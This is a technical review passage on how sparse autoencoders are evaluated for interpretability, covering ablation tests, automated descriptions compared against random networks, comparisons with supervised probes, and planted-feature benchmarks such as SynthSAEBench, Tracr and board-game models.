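An ablation can cause general damage as well as the intended effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) separates the two in a small network with planted features. It ablates the latent that matches a feature and divides the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. If the target falls by 0.8 and the others change by 0.02 on average, the ratio is 40. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affected the target about as much as the others. The paper recommends such a test even for latents whose direction exactly matches the feature's.

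More elaborate ablation tests have proved unreliable. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes spurious correlation removal. This test trains a classifier on biased data, for instance data in which all the doctors are male, then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran a version of this test on planted features and included an artificial SAE with the true features written into it. This perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On another ablation test, targeted probe perturbation, SAEs scored lower the longer they had trained.

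Spurious correlation removal was one of the measures that got worse in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. Given the findings above, that decline is weak evidence that the SAEs themselves got worse.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used separate parts of the data to train SAEs, interpret their latents and test the interpretations by intervention. Some of the latents most strongly associated with a concept failed the intervention test. Either those latents lacked the proposed function or the test missed a real effect, so the paper concludes that researchers must validate the intervention test as well.

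### Automated descriptions and random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to examine by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model the texts that activate a latent most strongly and ask it to describe the latent. To score the description, they give it to a language model along with new texts and ask the model to predict where the latent activates. In a variant called fuzzing, researchers mark certain words in the texts, and the model judges whether those words activated the latent.

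These scores can be quite repeatable. On one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured an average score of 0.839 and estimated that a difference of 0.016 between two runs would be meaningful. Repeatability doesn't establish whether a high score means that the SAE has found something the network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with networks that had learned nothing. They took the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights either with random numbers, in several ways, or with the original weights from before training. They trained TopK SAEs on each network and scored 100 latents from each SAE.

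For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Their explained variance was also similar in many settings. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network a new random vector each time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance. The scores can therefore reveal an absence of structure, but they often don't show whether structure came from training. The difference between trained and random networks was larger in small models, and earlier work on single-layer networks also found a clear difference.

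One possible explanation is that the structure is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, $\sum_i c_i \mathbf d_i$, perhaps one for each word. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf d_i = \sum_i c_i\,(W\mathbf d_i).$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse strengths $c_i$ are the same, so an SAE can still find a latent for each word, even if $W$ is random. Real networks also apply functions such as ReLU, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that a random network can make its input look even sparser. They did not determine whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in language models.

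The latents in random networks fit this account, because they tended to fire on only one or a few words. One latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In a trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different words and still matched their descriptions well, a difference that the average score does not show.

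Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. They also point out, as an objection to their own test, that a random network performs a simple computation by passing on information about the words, and that an SAE may describe this computation faithfully. This is a reasonable defence of the SAE, but it does not make the score evidence about learning. Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with a random GPT-2 raised the same doubt about such scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also cites the finding of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with random features can match trained ones on them.

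A useful latent can also have a wrong description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that explanation scores measure the quality of an explanation, not whether the feature is genuine.

### SAEs against supervised probes

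If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, those concepts should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification data sets, such as identifying front-page headlines or recognising ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this with methods that used the model's activations directly.

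With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, one might perform best by luck. The researchers therefore used one set of examples to choose the best method for each task and another to measure its performance. They compared the results with and without SAE classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, SAE classifiers were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as options slightly lowered average performance.

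SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced. They had seemed more likely to help in these cases, because a short list of meaningful concepts should make it harder to learn something irrelevant. Ordinary logistic regression also did better than an SAE classifier when some training labels were wrong, and usually when the test examples differed from the training examples.

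Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAEs in 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons why their own results differ. Bricken and colleagues used a single data set, which may have been one of the few where SAEs win. They also combined information from every word in the text, in a way that suits latents better than ordinary activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined words the same way, the share of tasks that SAEs won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. When they gave the competing methods a better way to combine words, the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

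Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for SAEs, on data sets related to safety. They used all the latents and reduced each one to on or off, but compared the results only with classifiers that used a single word's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues tried reducing latents to on or off and found that it made little difference. The dispute is mostly about whether both methods received equal effort. Kantamneni and colleagues made the more thorough comparison.

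In one successful case, a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar data set, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression could find such errors too, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

SAE latents may be true features even if a classifier using them does worse than a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage. The probe also has labelled examples of the concept it must detect, while the SAE is trained without any. Beating a probe would also be weak evidence that the latents are true features. In the tests with planted features, classifiers using almost any of the SAEs detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, but the average similarity between latents and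 true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79.

### A prediction that could fail outright

A guess about what an instruction does is easy to refute because it rules out almost every possible result. A guess about a feature could do the same if researchers used it to predict the effect of an untried edit before running the network.

Guo and colleagues come close to testing what a latent means, since a prediction that an output will rise is wrong if the output falls. But they derived their successful predictions from slopes, and every direction has a slope, even a random one. The predictions therefore show that the slopes are accurate, but not that the latent is a meaningful unit. To test its meaning, researchers would have to derive the prediction from the latent's description.

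Suppose researchers think that some of an SAE's latents stand for "blue", "red" and other colours, whatever the object's shape. They could identify these latents using only texts about squares and circles. They would then give the model a text about a blue triangle, turn off the "blue" latent and turn on the "red" one. The model should now answer that the object is red and still answer that it is a triangle. If the "blue" latent instead stood for "blue square", the edit would probably fail.

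This resembles how libLISA works out a field from a few bit strings and then tests it on others. Few claims about features yield so many predictions. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 900 ways to replace one colour with another on a given shape, and edits using just ten colour latents should produce the right result every time. The test would also give direct evidence about whether the network's code is compositional, since a code that merely listed coloured shapes would not support such edits.

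Researchers would need to decide beforehand what counts as a pass, for example that "red" becomes the model's most likely answer. They would also need to try the same edits with random directions of equal size. Testing many latents creates a further risk, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* emphasises. If each useless latent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about 820 out of 16,384 will pass.

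A failed test of a feature would be harder to interpret than a wrong sum from a processor. Even if the feature is correct, the edit might have produced an activation that no text ever causes, or another part of the network might have compensated for it. To find out how often correct features fail for these reasons, researchers would have to run the test on a network whose features they already know.

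## Planting known features and known programs in test systems

The table orders the main kinds of test system by what the experimenter supplies and shows which of the four conditions each one restores.

| What the experimenter supplies | Discrete, compositional code | Something to run | Designed units | Finite list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions, in artificial activations | Partly, since features are on or off but vary in strength | No | Yes | Yes |
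| Input features, for a small network that learns its own directions | Partly, for the same reason | Yes | Inputs yes, directions no | Yes |
| A whole program, compiled into weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rules of a board game | For the board | Yes | For the board | For the board |
| No units, only a limit on the number of connections | Not guaranteed | Yes | No | Not guaranteed |

### Artificial activations

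In the simplest test system, a program multiplies chosen directions by strengths and adds them up, and the SAE receives these sums instead of a network's activations. SAE researchers have long used such data, but according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, most of it had fewer than ten independent features or was designed for a single paper. Their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, combines correlation, hierarchy and superposition in one standard data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

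To make one activation, the generator first decides which features fire. It draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature, and feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ exceeds the threshold

$$\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's firing probability and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The commonest feature has a probability of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.25. The rarest has a probability of 0.0005 and a threshold of 3.29.

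Correlation comes from 25 random numbers $\epsilon_j$ that all the features share:

$$g_i = \sum_{j=1}^{25} F_{ij}\,\epsilon_j + \sqrt{\delta_i}\,\eta_i.$$

$\eta_i$ is specific to feature $i$, and $\delta_i$ keeps the total variance at 1. Two features with similar weights $F$ tend to fire together. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation between two of the $g_i$ is typically only about 0.05, positive or negative.

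The hierarchy imposes much stronger dependence. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where each parent has four children and each tree has three generations below its root. The generator switches off any child whose parent is inactive and allows at most one of the four siblings to fire, since an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. These rules would make children fire too rarely, so the generator draws them more often to compensate. If a parent fires on 20 per cent of samples and its child should fire on 5 per cent, the generator draws the child with 25 per cent probability, plus a correction for the siblings that might exclude it.

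Finally, each active feature gets a strength, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.

### Results by SAE design

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because they expect SAEs for language models to have too few latents as well. On average, 25 latents are active, about as many as the number of the 4,096 most common features active at once. F1 combines a latent's false alarms and misses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published the following averages over five runs.

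| SAE design | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 77.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 79.2% |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 79.5% |
| Standard (L1 penalty) | 0.556 | 0.604 | 76.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 83.5% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. A Matryoshka SAE applies the same rule but also has to reconstruct the activation separately from its first 128 latents, its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096.

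The two-feature hierarchy discussed earlier shows how this discourages absorption. Half of the activations are $\mathbf p$, and the other half are $\mathbf p + \mathbf c$. Suppose the first group contains only the latent for $\mathbf p$. If absorption switches that latent off whenever $\mathbf c$ is present, the group reconstructs nothing on $\mathbf p + \mathbf c$, and the squared error there is 2. If the latent keeps firing, the error is 1. In an ordinary SAE, switching the latent off need not increase the error, because another latent can reconstruct the missing $\mathbf p$.

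A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. It had the best reconstruction in the table but the worst F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions made the features overlap more, and Matching Pursuit then explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

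Geometry suggests why. Suppose the remainder is pure noise. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest will still have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the remainder, and subtracting the remainder's projection onto that direction removes about 1.7 per cent of its squared length. In 256 dimensions, the highest similarity is about 0.23, and the step removes about 5 per cent. So each step improves the reconstruction even if the chosen feature was never active.

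The ranking in the table depends on the experimental settings. With 20 active latents instead of 25, BatchTopK had a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka (0.753 against 0.746), though Matryoshka still had the best F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the fall in Matryoshka's score to latents that almost never fire. When they made each feature's strength vary much more, the standard SAE had the highest MCC, and they do not know why.

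No design came close to full recovery. Logistic regression, trained on labelled examples of the same 4,096 features, reached an F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features.

### How width and frequency limit the scores

An SAE with 4,096 of the true directions written into it would have an MCC of 1, but training would then lower it. In the discussion below *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's developers reports giving a decoder of the recommended width the true strengths, so that it had to learn only the directions. Its MCC was about 0.87.

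The hierarchy of $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$ can also explain this result. Suppose that the dictionary has room for $\mathbf p$ but not for $\mathbf c$, that $\mathbf c$ is present in a share $q$ of the cases where $\mathbf p$ fires, and that the latent for $\mathbf p$ always fires at the correct strength of 1. The direction with the lowest reconstruction error is then

$$\mathbf w = \mathbf p + q\,\mathbf c,$$

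and its cosine similarity with $\mathbf p$ is $1/\sqrt{1+q^2}$. For $q = 0.5$, this is 0.89. The tilt halves the average squared error on these inputs, from 0.5 to 0.25. A narrow SAE therefore mixes missing features into the latents it has, even with perfect knowledge of when the others fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging and regard it as part of the problem that a better design should solve. For the existing objective, though, 0.87 is a fairer standard for judging Matryoshka's 0.79 than 1 is.

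Width matters even more if the score covers every planted feature. If an SAE recovers 4,096 of the 16,384 directions perfectly and has no latents for the rest, scoring each feature by its similarity to the nearest latent gives an average of only about 0.35.

Frequency also limits recovery, because a rare feature contributes little to the loss. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how fast a decoder learns when the strengths are fixed. For an isolated feature, the size of each update is proportional to how often the feature fires. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench fires 800 times as often as the rarest, so plain gradient descent would need about 800 times as long to correct the same error in the rarest one. Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, only partly compensates. In the simplified case that the paper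 analyses, the rarest feature would still take at least √800 times as long, or about 28 times.

Vafaii and colleagues designed BeFOND, a method that corrects for frequency during learning. Instead of using an encoder, it adjusts the latents repeatedly for each input, and active latents suppress others that account for the same evidence. They compare this to finding wet grass, which rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so.

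With 16,384 latents, one for every planted feature, BeFOND did better than all the SAEs it was compared with, both at recovering directions and at detecting the rarest quarter of the features. Removing the suppression between latents reduced recovery, especially when features overlapped more. BeFOND recovered more from the same kind of data, so some of the failures of ordinary SAEs come from how they infer feature strengths and learn directions.

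### Equal width and equal sparsity

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trains SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, 20 of them active on average. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and the same average sparsity, so neither a narrow dictionary nor a wrong L0 can explain a failure. Because the features are independent, there is also no hierarchy to cause absorption.

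The paper tests two versions, one in which every feature fires equally often and one in which features fire with probabilities ranging from about three in a million to 6 per cent.

| Frequencies | Features recovered by TopK | Features recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 99.9% | Almost none |
| Unequal | 43% | 7 to 9% |

When all features occurred equally often, BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features occurred more often than others, each of the four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

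These results are less contradictory than they look, because a few features account for most of the activity. With the second set of frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features produce about 55 per cent of the activity, and the most common eighth produce about 71 per cent. An SAE could in principle explain about 71 per cent of the variance without any latents for the other seven-eighths. But TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other SAEs and explained no more of the variance, so explained variance did not reflect this difference.

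According to the paper, TopK does better because it has a hard limit of 20 latents per input, while the other designs have more freedom. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the true number of active features varies, typically between about 15 and 25, which should make BatchTopK's flexible limit a better fit.

A proof by Vafaii and colleagues suggests another reason. When directions overlap, the exact probability that a feature is present cannot depend only on one fixed reading of the activation. After training, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs compute each latent from one such reading, but in a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires also depends on how strongly all the others respond. This competition might help TopK separate overlapping features, although Vafaii and colleagues did not test whether it explains these results.

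TopK's near-perfect recovery shows that the first version was solvable, but the interference was severe. An absent feature's reading is typically off by $\sqrt{k/D}$, which is 0.45 here and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. The other designs may therefore do better with less overlap than their failures here suggest.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports results on SynthSAEBench that reverse part of the benchmark's own ranking. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.644, JumpReLU 0.441 and BatchTopK 0.322, and Matryoshka came last at 0.309. The benchmark's published table puts Matryoshka first, though it has no entry for plain TopK. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the new ones use each true feature's nearest latent instead of one-to-one pairs. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.825. If that average covers every feature, 4,096 latents could score at most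 about 0.35, so the dictionary must have been wider. Anyone claiming that one design recovers planted features best therefore needs to specify the score, the width and the sparsity.

### Random baselines on language models

The second half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses real activations, whose true features are unknown. It tests how much worse an SAE scores when some of its weights are kept at or near their random starting values. One version freezes the decoder, so its feature directions stay random. Another freezes the encoder. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder can train, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

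The paper compares them with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, automated descriptions, probing and editing. The probing test identifies properties such as the topic of a text from one or five latents. The editing test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

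The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Its random decoder is the version whose directions follow the spread of real activations.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
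| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version also scored close to the trained SAE on automated descriptions, with 0.88 against 0.90. The paper concludes that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but its significance tests support a weaker claim. Across several models, layers and designs, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of them and at editing in 20. With only three runs per version, a nonsignificant difference is also poor evidence that two versions are equal.

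The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start $\mathbf r$ can have the form

$$\mathbf w = 0.8\,\mathbf r + 0.6\,\mathbf u,$$

where $\mathbf u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $\mathbf r$. If training turns $\mathbf u$ towards a true feature, the latent's similarity with that feature can reach about 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The standard SAE's average on SynthSAEBench was also about 0.6, so a soft-frozen latent can learn about as much of a feature as some ordinary latents do.

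The paper correctly calculates that a random start has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature, but this does not rule out partial learning. Even when a latent must keep a similarity of 0.95 to its random start, it can still reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature. In that test the editing score fell only to 0.681, so much of the score survives a tighter restriction.

The random decoder is a cleaner test of the directions. It did clearly worse on editing but came surprisingly close on probing, where random guessing scores about 0.5. The paper suggests that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Its recommendation to run these baselines alongside any new design is sensible, because a probing score of 0.72 means little unless the reader knows that random directions score 0.69.

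TopK did no better against the random baselines than the other designs did. The paper infers that its success on planted features was an artefact of the simple data. That may be true, but the comparison cannot establish it. If these scores do not show whether an SAE has found features, TopK could have found them and still scored this way.

### Letting a network choose its directions

In artificial activations, the experimenter chooses the directions as well as the features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) left the directions to training in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an early and influential study of why networks might use superposition at all. Their network compresses a list of input features $\mathbf x$ into fewer hidden dimensions and then tries to restore it:

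$$\hat{\mathbf x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf x + \mathbf b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that the network has learned for one feature.

Two features and a single hidden dimension are enough to show why sharing can pay. Suppose that each feature is active independently with probability $p$, at a random strength between 0 and 1. The network could store only feature 1 and always guess the average for feature 2. Its mean squared error would be

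$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

It could instead store feature 1 as a positive number and feature 2 as a negative one. ReLU removes the unwanted negative reading, so the output is exact whenever at most one feature is active. When both are, they partly cancel, and the mean squared error over all inputs is

$$\frac{p^2}{3}.$$

The second arrangement is better when $p$ is below 4/7. For $p = 0.1$, sharing reduces the error from 0.031 to 0.003.

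Elhage and colleagues found a similar change in small trained networks. A network with two hidden dimensions and five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

This setup restores the oracle, since researchers can run the network and read the learned directions from $W$. It also shows that training can produce superposition without researchers designing it in. But the experimenter still chooses the input features, and the network only has to copy them. A language model has to compute something new from its input, and nobody gives it a list of features to preserve.

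The learned arrangements also differ from the random directions in SynthSAEBench. Some features form a regular pentagon, and the two features that share one dimension point in exactly opposite directions. If large networks also arrange features according to which ones occur together, random directions may be a poor model of their geometry.

### Compiled programs and board games

Compiled networks come closest to an instruction set, because the experimenter plants the computation as well as the features. To make such networks, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates programs directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture of most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

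One such program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "a x b x", it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network first marks each letter as 1 if it is x and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current letter. The experimenter knows which numbers in the network hold the marks, which hold the averages, and how the network computes the averages from the marks.

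This restores all four conditions but makes the test systems less realistic. Tracr normally gives each variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition to undo. Its creators also tried compressing the activations, which makes variables share dimensions. Even then, the programs are short and their weights don't resemble those of a trained network.

InterpBench (2024), by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, makes the weights more realistic by training networks to follow a known program. During training, the researchers copy part of the network's activations from one input to another. The output should then change as the program's output would if the corresponding variable changed. Copying parts that do not belong to the program should leave the output unchanged. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that InterpBench tests methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task,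 and does not apply directly to SAEs. Garriga-Alonso worked on both benchmarks.

Language models trained on lists of chess or Othello moves are less artificial test systems because ordinary training produces them. The moves determine the board position, so researchers have a complete list of facts about it, such as "there is a knight on f3". Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such facts to score SAEs and found that even the best ones scored lower than linear probes.

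However, the list describes the board, not the network. In an early study of Othello, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) found that linear probes read the colour of the piece on each square poorly, while more complex probes did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that linear probes work if they ask whose piece it is. Let $s$ be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when

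$$s\,t = 1.$$

For a black piece, the value along a direction that represents $s$ changes sign every turn, so no single direction gives the piece's colour throughout the game. The network represented the position in terms of "mine" and "theirs", while the researchers had started with "black" and "white". An SAE that found the network's variables would have scored badly against the researchers' original black-and-white list.

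### Networks with few connections

The sparse language models that OpenAI described in 2025 contain no planted features, because training determines what the few remaining connections do.

In one example, a model trained on Python code has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. OpenAI's researchers traced the computation through a few parts. One signal records that there is a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they removed the circuit's few connections.

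This prediction can clearly fail, and the model was not built to contain this circuit. But the test confirms an explanation of only one task and does not show that the list of the model's other computations is complete. Weight sparsity also does not make the code discrete, since the remaining weights and signals can vary continuously.

### What carries over to ordinary networks

SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. An SAE may fail on a language model because the model's activations don't fit this assumption. That can't explain a failure on SynthSAEBench, where the assumption is true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call the benchmark a lower bound and argue that a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model.

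This is a strong argument, but it depends on how difficult the planted data are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, or the right degree of correlation, hierarchy and superposition, so a method could fail because the benchmark has more overlap than a language model does. Failure is more convincing when it persists across many settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not vary the number of features, but they varied correlation, hierarchy, superposition, and how often and how strongly features fire, and no design recovered the features fully.

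Success on planted data is much weaker evidence, because a method may exploit something peculiar to that data. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, the benchmark's developer asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench and let it run experiments with occasional guidance. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 within about two days, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One improvement adapted a 2010 algorithm that refines the encoder's first estimate. On language models, this algorithm seemed to break with the setting that worked best on the benchmark, and with gentler settings the developer could not distinguish any effect from noise. He suspects that Claude had partly fitted its changes to this one data set, and planned to test the changes on a range of synthetic models.

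The results for BeFOND are more encouraging, because it did better on a language model as well as on planted features. On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 latents, Vafaii and colleagues report an editing score of 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK after the same amount of training. In probing with a single latent, BeFOND scored 0.789 and the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.774. Partly random SAEs can score well on similar tests, so a comparison with a version of BeFOND that had random directions would make this evidence stronger.

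Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have a more general reply to doubts about realism. Known behaviours of SAEs on language models reappear in their data, which they take as evidence that results on the benchmark transfer to real models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of individual latents despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite. Supervised probes beat SAEs. Allowing more active latents reduces misses but increases false alarms. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

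The agreement makes the benchmark more credible than one chosen only for convenience. But it shows only that the planted structure can produce these behaviours, and another structure might produce them too. Researchers also knew about all five behaviours before the benchmark existed, so none was a prediction that could have failed. Part of the comparison relies on SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using SAEBench's two faulty ablation tests and finds its other tests noisier than researchers had assumed.

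That criticism shows how planted features can also be used to check the tests that rank SAEs, a use that depends less on realism. On SynthSAEBench, the audit compared trained SAEs with the perfect one described earlier and with other controls of known quality, including SAEs with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled. A good test should rank the perfect SAE above the trained ones, and the random and shuffled ones below them. If it can't do this on simple data whose true features are known, there is little reason to trust its rankings on a language model.

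Researchers could test whether the benchmark resembles real networks by using it to predict something they have not yet observed. For example, if Matching Pursuit reconstructs well partly by fitting the noise between overlapping features, its advantage over other SAEs should be larger in narrow language models than in wide ones that represent about as many features. Nobody can count the features, but researchers could train models of different widths on the same text and compare them. They could also plant curved features, or features that follow some other theory of representation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing how SAEs train on such data and on language models, which could help test the theories.
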